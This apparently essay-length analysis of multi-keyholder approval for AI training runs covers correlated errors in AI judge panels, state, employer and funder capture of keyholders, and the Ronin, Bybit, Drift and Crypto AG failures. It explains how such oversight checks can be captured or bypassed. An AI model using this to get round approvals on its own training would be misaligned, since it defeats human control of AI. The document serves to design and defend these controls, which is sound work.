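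A panel of nine models from seven developers is a fairer test of the formula than copies of one model. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had such a panel decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent models. The panel was right 72% of the time, about as often as its best single member, whereas Kohli estimates that independent judges would have reached 94%. The normal approximation with 2.2 voters gives 71%, close to the measured 72%, although the models chose among three labels rather than two.

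Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from two companies, and when all nine models agreed they were still wrong 9% of the time. A larger panel in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) was worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes on similar tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a higher figure, 3.5 independent votes for ten models, and adds that even a unanimous vote provides no more evidence than that. Keyholders who each consult a different AI adviser could therefore still receive advice with much the same mistakes.

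People seem to do better than the models, though by less than one might hope. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on his three sets of questions. He sampled their answers from pooled totals, so this estimate is rougher than the one for the models.

### What carries over to keyholders

Jury theorems assume that the question being decided has a right answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the theorems' main metaphysical assumption. There is a right answer to whether a model will be able to help build a weapon, but there may not be one to how much risk a country should accept for a medical advance. If there isn't, a majority vote shows only what most keyholders prefer.

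Where there is a right answer, the effective number limits how much extra keyholders improve the group's judgement. Suppose four of the 36 pairs among nine keyholders share an employer and have a correlation of 0.5, while the other 32 pairs have a correlation of 0.1 because everyone reads the same safety report. The average correlation is about 0.14, which makes the group equivalent to 4.2 independent judges. Giving everyone a separate employer raises that to 5. Halving the correlation among the other 32 pairs instead, for example by commissioning a second report, has the same effect. A weak correlation across a whole group can therefore reduce the effective number as much as a strong correlation between a few members.

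Correlated errors proportionally increase the failure rate of strict rules the most. Suppose a run is dangerous and each keyholder has a 30% chance of thinking it safe. If they judge independently, a 5-of-9 rule wrongly approves the run 10% of the time and a 7-of-9 rule 0.4% of the time. If they follow a common source 45% of the time, as in the leader model, these rates rise to 23% and 8%. The stricter rule is still safer, but it fails 18 times as often as it would if the keyholders judged independently.

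None of this measures resistance to capture, because capture is deliberate rather than accidental. If nine reviewers at one firm made unrelated mistakes, their effective number would be nine, but the firm could still tell them all how to decide.

The effective number can be misleading even if capture strikes at random. In the invented group of nine, funder F pays four keyholders, so six of the 36 pairs always fall together. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.17, and the effective number is 3.9. A group with a common cause of β = 0.2 looks slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.18 and an effective number of 3.6. Yet the funder group has a 4.1% chance of losing five keyholders, about twice the other group's 2.0%. The average over pairs does not reflect that one event can take four of the five approvals needed.

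Steady pressure in one direction may produce no correlation between votes. In Karge's more general formula, the correlation depends on how much the leader's answers vary, so a leader who is always wrong produces none. Suppose a company assures the keyholders that every dangerous run is safe, and each of them independently believes it half the time. On dangerous runs, each keyholder's chance of being right falls from 70% to 35%, and the majority of nine is right only 17% of the time. The correlation between their votes is still zero, so they count as nine independent judges in the formula.

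## What ties can put several keyholders under one capturer?

The calculations for the invented group treated every tie alike, assuming that whoever captured an employer, funder or government also controlled every keyholder attached to it. Real ties differ in how quickly a capturer can use them and how much room they leave keyholders to resist. A government can act overnight and in secret, while a foundation may have to wait a year for grants to come up for renewal. People who share a conviction may approve the same bad run even if nobody has captured them.

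### Orders that nobody may mention

A state can order keyholders to hand over their keys and forbid them to mention the order. Section 49 of Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets police and other agencies, with the right permission, demand a key. Refusal carries up to two years in prison, or five in national security cases. The notice can also require secrecy, and telling anyone about it carries up to five years. The Act exempts keys intended and used only for electronic signatures, so a keyholder who also encrypts email with the approval key would lose that protection.

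In 2013 the FBI wanted information about one customer of Lavabit, an encrypted email service that Ladar Levison ran in Texas. A federal court ordered him to hand over the private key that protected the traffic of about 400,000 customers. He first supplied it as eleven pages of tiny print, and the court fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy. After about three weeks of dispute over the key, he closed the service, under orders not to explain why. The public learned the reason only when the court unsealed the papers that autumn.

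It is less clear whether a state can order someone to approve an act rather than surrender a key. In 2016 a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's phone. Apple publicly refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court ruled on the question.

Secrecy makes it much safer for a capturer to approach keyholders. In the earlier example, any refusal would expose the briber, so the chance of getting five approvals was 1 in 100,000. If those who refuse must keep quiet, the state can approach all nine keyholders, which raises the chance to 90 in 100,000. Keyholders presumably comply with court orders more often than they accept bribes. If each had an even chance of complying, the state would get five approvals 50% of the time, compared with 3% if the first refusal ended the attempt.

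Some companies try to get around secrecy with a warrant canary, a regular statement that they have received no secret orders, which they stop publishing if one arrives. Courts have not settled whether this is lawful.

### Five ways a state can reach a keyholder

The table of nine keyholders lists one country for each. But a state can have leverage over someone through their citizenship, residence, family, assets or the place where the key is kept, and these may involve five different states.

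A government can have power over its citizens even after they move abroad. Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive living in France, ignored two subpoenas to testify in criminal trials in Washington. The court fined him for contempt, and the US Supreme Court upheld the fines in 1932. He stayed in France, but the law let the court seize his US property to pay them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support state intelligence work and keep it secret, though lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends abroad.

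A state can most quickly coerce keyholders who live in its territory, because its police can reach them in person. It can also put pressure on keyholders abroad through relatives who stayed behind. In 2018 Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, said that Chinese authorities had detained relatives of several of its Washington-based Uyghur journalists. The journalists could still refuse to change their reporting, and could speak publicly about the detentions, but keyholders in that position might well stay silent to protect their families.

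The key itself may be in another country, where police can seize a signing device from an office or a safe. If a cloud company stores a copy, the company's nationality can matter more than the server's location, since the US CLOUD Act of 2018 obliges American providers to disclose data they control wherever they store it. A keyholder can keep the provider from disclosing a usable key by encrypting the copy and keeping the password elsewhere.

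In the invented group, six keyholders are directly subject to country P's law, so a 7-of-9 rule would stop P from approving a run alone. But suppose that K7 lives in Q and has parents in P, and that K8 keeps an unencrypted key with a company based in P. P could then put pressure on K7 through the parents and get K8's key from the company, which would bring its total to eight keys, enough to approve a run.

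### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

A state can also put pressure on foreigners abroad by frightening the companies that serve them. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes, genocide and similar offences. The United States is not a member. In February 2025, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister, President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on the court's officials, starting with the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. According to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*, the United States had listed 17 people under the order by early October 2026.

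Sanctions work by threatening third parties. As Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) explains, an American company such as Microsoft risks civil and criminal penalties if it serves a listed person. Foreign firms feel the threat too, because they could lose access to the US banking system, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026). The reported effects fell on officials from Britain, Canada, France, Georgia, Peru and Slovenia:

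- Quell (2025), in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*, reported for the Associated Press that Khan, who is British, had lost his email account and that banks had blocked his accounts in Britain.
- Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards at once, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Banks in the Netherlands and Canada had issued them, Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* adds.
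- Beti Hohler, a Slovenian judge, told the European Parliament that companies had cancelled her accounts overnight without notice. ERR's *Mitmed ICC kohtunikud jäid USA sanktsioonide hammasrataste vahele*, which relays her remarks from *The Times*, also quotes the Georgian judge Gocha Lordkipanidze, who could not send money home to pay someone who was helping a relative.

Microsoft has disputed part of the story. ICC staff told Quell that the company had cancelled Khan's email address, and Microsoft did not answer her request for comment. Later that month, Microsoft (2025) said that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the official, and that it had never suspended services to the ICC. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president in Britain, told MPs that the ICC had made the decision to cut Khan off (Business and Trade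 Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The MPs replied that Khan had lost his account because of the sanction, regardless of who cut him off. Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct an "inaccuracy" in this evidence, according to a summary from *The Register* in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*.

It is unclear from these statements who switched off the account. This makes little difference for keyholders, since in both versions the organisation kept its email and the targeted person lost his. Milward's version would have been more worrying if it had stood, because it implies that a threatened institution will disconnect its own official.

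There is little sign that the sanctions changed the judges' decisions. Prost told the Associated Press that she and her colleagues were undeterred, and Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, a Peruvian judge, said that she would carry on, though her daughters could no longer attend conferences in the United States. These statements don't rule out that a judge softened a ruling. The damage to the court's work is clearer. Quell reported that six senior officials had left over concerns about sanctions and that some non-governmental organisations had stopped working with the court, one of which no longer answered the court's emails. Quell also reported that an investigation in Sudan had stopped, according to a lawyer for the prosecutor working on it. The court's lawyers told American staff that they risked arrest if they went home to visit family.

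Sanctions on keyholders are better suited to blocking runs than to forcing wrongful approval. A state that disconnected five of nine keyholders could stop every run under a 5-of-9 rule, even if all five defied it. To start a run, it would need some of them to give in.

The United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself on 9 October 2026. Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026) reprints the announcement, in which the State Department calls the court a threat to US sovereignty. A licence permits the court's ordinary operations for 180 days, and the department says it may adjust the licence depending on whether member states address its concerns. The sanction therefore pressures governments as well as judges, and the 180-day limit gives them a deadline.

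The listings are public, so the other keyholders would know at once who was under pressure. The effects are harder to interpret. Nazhat Shameem Khan, a deputy prosecutor, said that when her card fails she is never sure whether the cause is a glitch or the sanction. Companies may also get time to adjust. OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026), a Treasury licence, allowed 30 days to wind down dealings with people listed on 18 August, including the court's president, Tomoko Akane.

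Legal relief comes more slowly, and sometimes one person at a time. Eric Iverson, the American prosecutor investigating Sudan, won temporary protection in a US court, but it covered only him, so his colleagues would have to bring their own cases. Three ICC judges are now suing to overturn both their own sanctions and the order behind them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. The European Union's Blocking Statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, is another possible defence. But a possible European fine is unlikely to sway banks that fear far larger American ones, according to IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026).

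### Shared tools and suppliers

The ICC's suppliers could withdraw services but couldn't issue a ruling in a judge's name. But a company that stores keyholders' keys, or a state that controls it, could sign for all its customers within seconds, and they would have no chance to refuse. A maker of signing devices could do much the same with an update that makes the devices display one request and sign another. Outsiders would see five valid approvals, and the keyholders might not find out until the run had started.

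Cybernews reports that the ICC replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product, after Khan's disconnection. US companies can still provide the court with email, hosting and video calls, but only under another licence, which the Treasury issued with the October sanctions and can withdraw.

Keyholders who use different brands of device may still share a supplier. In 2017 researchers found that a code library in chips made by Infineon had been generating weak cryptographic keys for years. The chips were in Estonian identity cards and some Yubico security keys, among other products, so two keyholders with different devices could have had the same flaw without knowing it. Keyholders who want separate suppliers would need to check the brand, the chip maker and the software developer.

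### Employers and funders

An employer can try to get several approvals with one email, and whether the staff can refuse depends on what they would lose by refusing. A worker in the United States on an H-1B visa who loses their job generally has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Shares can bind staff as strongly as wages. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or else lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he had not known about the clause, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise. A keyholder who resigned over a bad order under such terms could not tell the other keyholders why without risking the loss of shares already earned.

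A funder usually has to move more slowly, because grants come up for renewal once a year or less often, which gives a grantee who expects trouble time to look for other money. But a foundation can decline to renew a grant without giving a reason, and grantees can guess what it wants without being told. Outsiders may be able to see who funds a keyholder, but not which approvals the keyholder gave in the hope of renewal.

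Appointments can also put several keyholders under one capturer. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen measured the share of directors at US companies who had joined after the chief executive took office. The larger that share, the less closely a chief executive's dismissal was tied to poor results, even when those directors counted as independent under the usual rules.

Appointing keyholders for a long, fixed, non-renewable term and paying them in advance would reduce the influence of employers and funders, but it would also make a corrupt keyholder harder to remove.

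### The OpenAI board in November 2023

Pressure can also come from people who neither employ nor pay the keyholders. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and most of its directors held no shares in the company. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist.

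Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman a job on the Monday. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened in a letter to follow him unless the board resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Press reports said that a planned sale of employees' shares, at a company valuation of about $86 billion, was now in doubt. Sutskever signed the letter too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed with two new directors.

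Participants disagree about what this pressure was. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said Altman had repeatedly misled the board. She said staff had heard they must choose between his return and the company's destruction, and that some feared retaliation if they opposed him. She had earlier told the *Wall Street Journal* that a company lawyer had warned her the directors could be breaching their legal duties if OpenAI collapsed.

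The new board commissioned an inquiry from the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI's summary, it found that the old directors had acted within their discretion, that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two new directors, wrote in *The Economist* that the inquiry had found no concern about product safety behind the dismissal. The staff can therefore be seen as having corrected a hasty decision, or as having joined the investors in overriding a check on the chief executive. The public record does not show how many signed out of loyalty, fear or concern for their shares.

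In both accounts, the decision lasted less than five days. Owning no shares did not protect the directors, because the staff of the company they controlled could leave. Keyholders to AI chips would be better placed in one respect, because staff departures would not remove the chips. They would face similar pressure, though, if the company could move its training run to chips outside their control. Unlike a secret order, this case played out in public, but the publicity increased the pressure on the directors.

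### Shared outlook

Keyholders who share the same convictions may each freely approve the same dangerous run, believing it right. A capturer who understands those convictions needs only to present the run in a way that appeals to them, and never has to give an order that a keyholder could refuse or report.

Discussion can make this worse. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie put 63 people from two Colorado towns, one mostly liberal and one mostly conservative, into ten like-minded groups to discuss climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards, the liberal groups had generally moved further left and the conservative ones further right, and members of each group agreed with each other more, even in anonymous answers. The experiment involved brief conversations about political values, so it is only indirect evidence about how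 experts judge a technical file.

Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, which he based on policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, has weaker support. Reviews of later experiments found no consistent evidence that close-knit groups make worse decisions. Groups seem to be at greater risk when their members start from the same view than when they like each other.

Social circles can also help a capturer find the next keyholder. In 1934 Arnold Deutsch, a Soviet intelligence officer, recruited Kim Philby, a recent Cambridge graduate, who suggested his friends Donald Maclean and Guy Burgess. The three later worked in different parts of the British state and would have looked separate on a list of employers. In 1951, when investigators closed in on Maclean, Philby used Burgess to warn him. Captured keyholders, like honest ones, can thus use a shared circle to warn each other. In a 2008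 study for the US Defense Department, Katherine Herbig found that most Americans who had begun spying since 1990 had volunteered, and that divided loyalty had become a more common motive than money. Her data cover only spies whom investigators identified.

Choosing keyholders with different convictions would make it harder to capture several of them through one shared belief, but some shared commitment keeps keyholders to their duty. Prost and Ibáñez kept working under sanctions because they believed in judicial independence. A group with nothing in common might include people who would sell their approval to the first bidder. Commitment to a procedure, such as never approving a run without reading its safety tests, gives a capturer less to exploit than commitment to an answer, such as the belief that faster AI progress is always good. In practice the two kinds of commitment often come together,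 because people tend to learn procedures and opinions in the same places.

One dissenter among nine keyholders may help by more than casting a single vote. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer, and they went along with the actors about a third of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, they went along only about a quarter as often. But the right answer was obvious in those experiments, and it may not be when keyholders judge whether a training run is safe.

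| Tie | How fast it works | Can keyholders refuse or warn others? | Would outsiders notice? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret legal order | Days to weeks | Refusal risks prison, and so does a warning | Rarely, until courts unseal papers | Keyholders in several jurisdictions, keys used only for signing |
| Sanctions | Overnight to a month | Yes, but they may lose the means to approve | Yes, though not every effect | Suppliers and banks outside the sanctioning state's reach |
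| Relatives or assets abroad | Days | Yes, at a cost to family or savings | Only if the keyholder speaks | Disclosure of such ties, replacements ready |
| Company that holds the keys | Seconds | No, they may not know | Not from the signatures | Keys on keyholders' own devices, from different makers |
| Employer | Hours to days | Yes, if they can afford dismissal | Sometimes | Separate employers, protection from dismissal |
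| Funder | Months to a year | Yes, and they have time to find other money | The payments perhaps, the influence seldom | Long fixed terms paid in advance |
| Staff and investors of the controlled company | Days | Yes, but the company may fall apart | Yes | Control over assets that cannot leave |
| Shared outlook | No capturer needed | They see nothing to refuse | The views perhaps, the effect seldom | A mix of views, a shared commitment to procedure |

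## Have separate keyholders fallen together in practice?

Cryptocurrency firms guard large sums with thresholds much like the 5-of-9 rule, so thieves have a strong motive to collect the required approvals. Thieves did so at Ronin, Bybit and Drift between 2022 and 2026. Crypto AG is an older case that involves no approvals. Its hidden owners could read the secret messages of many governments because those governments had all bought from the company.

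### Ronin: four keys and a forgotten permission

The company Sky Mavis built Ronin, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly), for its online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a "bridge" that held their deposits on Ethereum, a much larger blockchain. Nine computers called validators each held their own key to the bridge, which paid out once five had signed.

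Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, which left it one short of the five approvals it needed, like funder F in the invented group. Axie DAO, a separate organisation, ran another. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO in November 2021 for help handling a surge in users, and Axie DAO authorised the company to sign various transactions on its behalf. They ended the arrangement in December, but nobody withdrew the authorisation.

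On 23 March 2022 an attacker obtained all five approvals through one company, Sky Mavis, by signing with its four validators and using an old authorisation to get Axie DAO's signature. Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) traces the break-in to one of many employees whom attackers were constantly targeting with deceptive messages.

The thief took 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth a dollar. Cryptonews' *The Bybit Hack Explained* puts the total at $625 million. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and noticed the theft only six days later, when a user complained that they could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

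If Sky Mavis and each outside validator had a 10% chance of falling in a year, the company's four keys alone would have put the bridge's yearly risk at 4.1%, the same as for funder F. The forgotten authorisation also put Axie DAO's signature within reach, which raised the risk to 10%, so nine validators protected the bridge no better than one would have.

Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight of nine and replaced its own validators. It had 11 validators by the time of its postmortem, and planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. The small number of validators, which Sky Mavis blamed for the theft, only partly explains it. More importantly, one company could supply every approval the rule required, so new validators would help only if other organisations ran them.

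The higher threshold also made withdrawals easier to block. Sky Mavis had originally chosen a threshold of five because some validators fell behind the network. If each validator were unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others, an 8-of-9 rule would stop withdrawals about 23% of the time, compared with 0.09% under the old rule. Sky Mavis could also have blocked withdrawals alone, since two missing validators were now enough.

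### Bybit: separate keys, one signing page

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept some of its ether in a wallet that required several people to approve each transfer. On 21 February 2025, three signers approved what looked like a legitimate transaction, and thieves emptied the wallet. The estimated loss was $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion.

Each signer had a separate key and computer, but all three used the same web page to view and approve the transaction. The page came from Safe, the wallet's software supplier, and thieves had altered it to display one transaction and submit another for signature. According to Digital Money Box's *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, investigators found the altered code on all three signers' computers. The code acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet and one other address, so most of Safe's other customers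 would have seen nothing unusual.

Bybit hired two security firms, Sygnia and Verichains, to investigate, and said that neither had found a break-in to Bybit's own systems. DL News quotes Sygnia's conclusion that the malicious code came from Safe's infrastructure. Bybit had an interest in that result, but Safe confirmed it despite having reason to dispute it. Safe's investigation with the security firm Mandiant found that the thieves had got in through one developer's laptop, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The developer was one of very few staff with the access the thieves needed.

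The thieves therefore obtained three approvals by compromising one laptop at a supplier. More signers wouldn't have helped if they had all trusted the same page. A count of keyholders doesn't include the tools they rely on, such as this page.

The signers had another source of information, because they approved transactions on hardware devices with their own screens. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they signed without verifying the full details there. Without independent checks, their separate keys gave little protection. Checking might not have been easy, as such devices often show only a code that few people can interpret. But if one signer had spotted the mismatch and warned the others, the theft would probably have failed.

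The Safe Ecosystem Foundation, which promotes the software, announced that Safe had rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced all its credentials. Safe also promised to lead an industry effort to make transactions easier to verify. Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) describes new audits, stronger wallets and better information security. Rebuilding the supplier's systems makes the same break-in harder, but signers who all use one web page still depend on whoever controls it. Easier verification would do more, because each signer could then catch a false display.

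### Drift: a shared tie or a low threshold?

Drift is an exchange on the Solana blockchain. A Security Council of five people controlled its most important settings, and any two of them could change those settings immediately. On 1 April 2026 thieves took over the council's powers using approvals that they had deceived two members into signing in advance. Drift put the loss at about $280 million in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). Security firm BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) puts it at $285.3 million.

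The two members had been exposed to the same group of people. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the group posed as a trading firm from autumn 2025. Its members met Drift's staff at conferences, helped fix minor problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own. They also broke into the devices of at least two Drift contributors, according to Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol*. Drift later attributed the theft to hackers linked to North Korea.

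BlockSec's reconstruction does not support the claim that Drift had lowered the threshold from three to two shortly before the theft. A council member was replaced on 27 March, but BlockSec gives the requirement as two of five both before and after that date. BlockSec used blockchain records and Drift's official timeline, but wrote two days after the theft, before Drift had published a full postmortem.

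Four Pillars' *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* attributes the theft to the low threshold and the lack of other safeguards. The arithmetic partly supports this. If each of five members independently had a 10% chance of being compromised in a year, a 2-of-5 rule would have an 8.1% chance of failing that year, only slightly better than a single keyholder. A 3-of-5 rule would have a 0.86% chance. The theft can therefore be explained without any tie between the members.

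But a patient group that targets the whole council raises every member's risk at the same time. Suppose such a group appears one year in four, each member then has a 40% chance of being deceived, and nobody is deceived in other years. Each member's overall annual risk is still 10%.

| Approval rule | Members fall independently | One group works on all five |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 8.1% | 17% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 7.9% |

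With independent members, the third approval cuts the risk more than ninefold, but against the patient group it only halves it.

Which column is closer to Drift's situation depends on how many members the thieves tried to deceive. If they tried all five and only two fell for it, requiring a third approval would have stopped them on that occasion. If they tried two and deceived both, they might have deceived a third. BlockSec and Crowell & Moring don't give that number. The best clue is how quickly the thieves recovered after the change of member on 27 March invalidated the approvals they had already collected. BlockSec concluded that they had enough new ones by 30 March, which suggests they had a dependable way of reaching the council rather than luck with two members.

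In response, Drift suspended deposits and withdrawals. Crowell & Moring recommend majority thresholds and a delay of one to three days between approval and execution. A delay would help against either kind of risk, because the thieves made 31 withdrawals in only about 12 minutes. With a day's warning, the three members who hadn't approved the change could have raised the alarm.

### Crypto AG: a supplier with hidden owners

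Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made cipher machines, which scramble messages so that outsiders cannot read them. More than 120 countries bought its products, according to a *Washington Post* investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. These governments shared no approval rule, and each chose its own supplier and guarded its own secrets. To read all their messages, a spy would seemingly have had to defeat each government separately.

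In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the purchase behind shell companies and bearer shares, which require no owner's name in the registration documents. Only one member of the new board knew that the CIA was involved. The company made secure machines for friendly governments and weakened ones for the rest. At times, including in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the US National Security Agency decoded and searched for intelligence came from its machines.

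Many of Crypto's customers were rivals. India and Pakistan both bought from it, and so did Iran and Iraq, which were at war for most of the 1980s. The CIA and the BND still reached both sides through the supplier. Choosing rivals as keyholders makes them less likely to conspire, but it does not protect against a compromised device that they all buy.

Suspicion of the supplier protected some governments but not others. The Soviet Union and China distrusted Crypto's links to the West and never bought from it. Iran knew that Libya also used Crypto machines, and it grew suspicious in 1986 when President Reagan's account of messages between Tripoli and East Berlin implied that the United States had read them. It arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992, released him after nine months for $1 million, and resumed buying almost at once. Argentina suspected its machines after the Falklands War, but Crypto's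 scientific adviser, who was secretly working with the CIA, persuaded it that they were safe.

The *Post*'s account relies on internal CIA and BND histories, whose writers were celebrating their own success. But the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, confirmed in its inquiry report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), that foreign intelligence services had owned the company and that the company had exported weak devices. The committee said it had no doubt that the CIA history was authentic, though it found errors in details about Switzerland.

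According to SecurityWeek, the inquiry found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service knew of the ownership from autumn 1993, but the government learned of it only in late 2019. The committee nevertheless believes that Crypto never supplied weak devices to the Swiss authorities, and considers it important that they could test the devices and even influence their design.

The BND sold its share because it feared exposure. The Swiss committee dates the BND's withdrawal to the end of 1993, while Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* lists the CIA as sole owner from June 1994. The CIA carried on until 2018, when it sold the company's assets. Publicity about the Iranian arrest led at least six countries to cancel or suspend their contracts, but many others kept using the machines.

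The Swiss committee concluded that its government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers. If keyholders in nine countries each had a domestic supplier whose designs their own experts could inspect, no single supplier could compromise them all. But few countries have such suppliers, and relying on one would expose a keyholder to more pressure from within its own country.

Operators of other systems have also concealed common control. WoSign, a company that issues certificates vouching for websites' identities, hid its purchase of a competitor, StartCom. Some operators on Tor, a network that conceals who is visiting a website, have run many relays without declaring that the relays belonged together.

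### What the four cases can and cannot show

The table compares the protection that each arrangement offered on paper with what the capturer actually had to overcome.

| Case | Protection on paper | What the capturer compromised | What the parties shared | Loss | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | Five of nine validators | One company, through one employee | An operator and an old authorisation | About $625 million | Threshold of eight, more validators |
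| Bybit, 2025 | Three signers with separate keys | One supplier, through one developer's laptop | A signing page | $1.4–1.5 billion | Supplier's systems rebuilt, new audits |
| Drift, 2026 | Two of five council members | Two members | A false business partner | $280–285 million | Withdrawals suspended, delays and a higher threshold recommended |
| Crypto AG, 1970–2018 | Over 120 governments choosing for themselves | One company | A supplier with hidden owners | Secret messages over decades | Some customers left |

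These four cases were included because the protection failed, so they are weak evidence of how often thresholds fail. A thief who steals three of the five keys needed and gives up may leave no trace, and a firm that notices has little reason to announce it. A failure rate can't be calculated from these cases without knowing how many groups use multi-party control and how many attacks they have survived.

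Some failures also stay hidden. People eventually notice missing money, though at Ronin that took six days. Crypto AG's customers had no missing money to notice, and most of them never found out about the operation while it lasted. Wrongful approval of an AI training run could also go unnoticed, especially if the keyholders believed they had judged it properly.

The three thefts also appear to share a source. The FBI attributed those at Ronin and Bybit to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea, and Drift blamed hackers linked to the same state. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026) cites figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis, according to which North Korea stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, around 60% of the world total. Its hackers specialise in deceiving staff and breaking into their computers. The thefts are therefore good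 evidence about that route to capture, but almost no evidence about court orders, sanctions or the threat of dismissal.

Stealing money also differs from seizing political power. A thief needs control for only a few minutes, but victims can sometimes recover part of the loss. Sky Mavis's owners and investors guaranteed users' money, and Bybit (2026) announced that a US court had frozen some of its stolen assets. The thieves also lose a good deal of the money when they launder it, according to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.

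A large AI training run takes weeks or months, so if the chips needed fresh approvals along the way, honest keyholders would have time to discover a deception and stop the run. Once the run had finished, though, the capturer could copy the trained model, and no court could freeze all the copies. A government that had captured the keyholders might not need to hide what it had done.

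## What does the Nakamoto coefficient measure, and what does it miss?

Ronin's bridge had nine validators, but a thief needed to break into only one company to get five signatures. Blockchain researchers measure this kind of weakness with the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of separate entities that together control enough of a system to take it over. It is named after Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor.

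A blockchain has no central operator, so its computers need a rule for deciding who adds the next batch of transactions, called a block. In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add each block by solving a numerical puzzle, and anyone with more than half of the total computing power can eventually outpace everyone else and undo recent payments. In Ethereum, validators vote with coins they have deposited as a stake. A group with more than a third of the stake can therefore stop the network from settling transactions, and one with two-thirds can settle blocks on its own.

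### The smallest group that can take over

Srinivasan and Lee, in *Quantifying Decentralization*, proposed the coefficient in July 2017. To calculate it, rank the entities by share, largest first, and add up the shares until the total passes one half. If s₁ is the largest share, s₂ the next largest and so on, the coefficient is

the smallest k for which s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > 0.5

Five miners with 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the computing power have a Nakamoto coefficient of 2, because no miner has a majority and the top two together have 55%.

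Srinivasan and Lee set the threshold at 51%, but *SoK* (Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers measure decentralization, points out that any majority is enough. It recommends a threshold of 33% for networks like Ethereum. For a group of keyholders, the threshold is the m approvals the rule requires, or n−m+1 if the capturer wants to block approval.

A blockchain depends on more than its miners. Srinivasan and Lee divided Bitcoin and Ethereum into six subsystems: mining, the software that users run, the developers who write it, exchanges, the countries where the computers are located, and ownership of the coins. They calculated a coefficient for each and took the lowest as the system's coefficient, because capturing any essential subsystem would compromise the whole. Both systems scored 1 because more than half of Bitcoin's computers ran Bitcoin Core and more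 than half of Ethereum's ran geth.

*Measuring the Concentration of Control in Contemporary Ethereum* (Brown, 2023) extends the list of subsystems and combines them into a weighted average, giving less weight to those whose failure would do less damage. An average is useful for following trends, but it lets a strong subsystem make up for a weak one, even though a capturer would attack the weak one.

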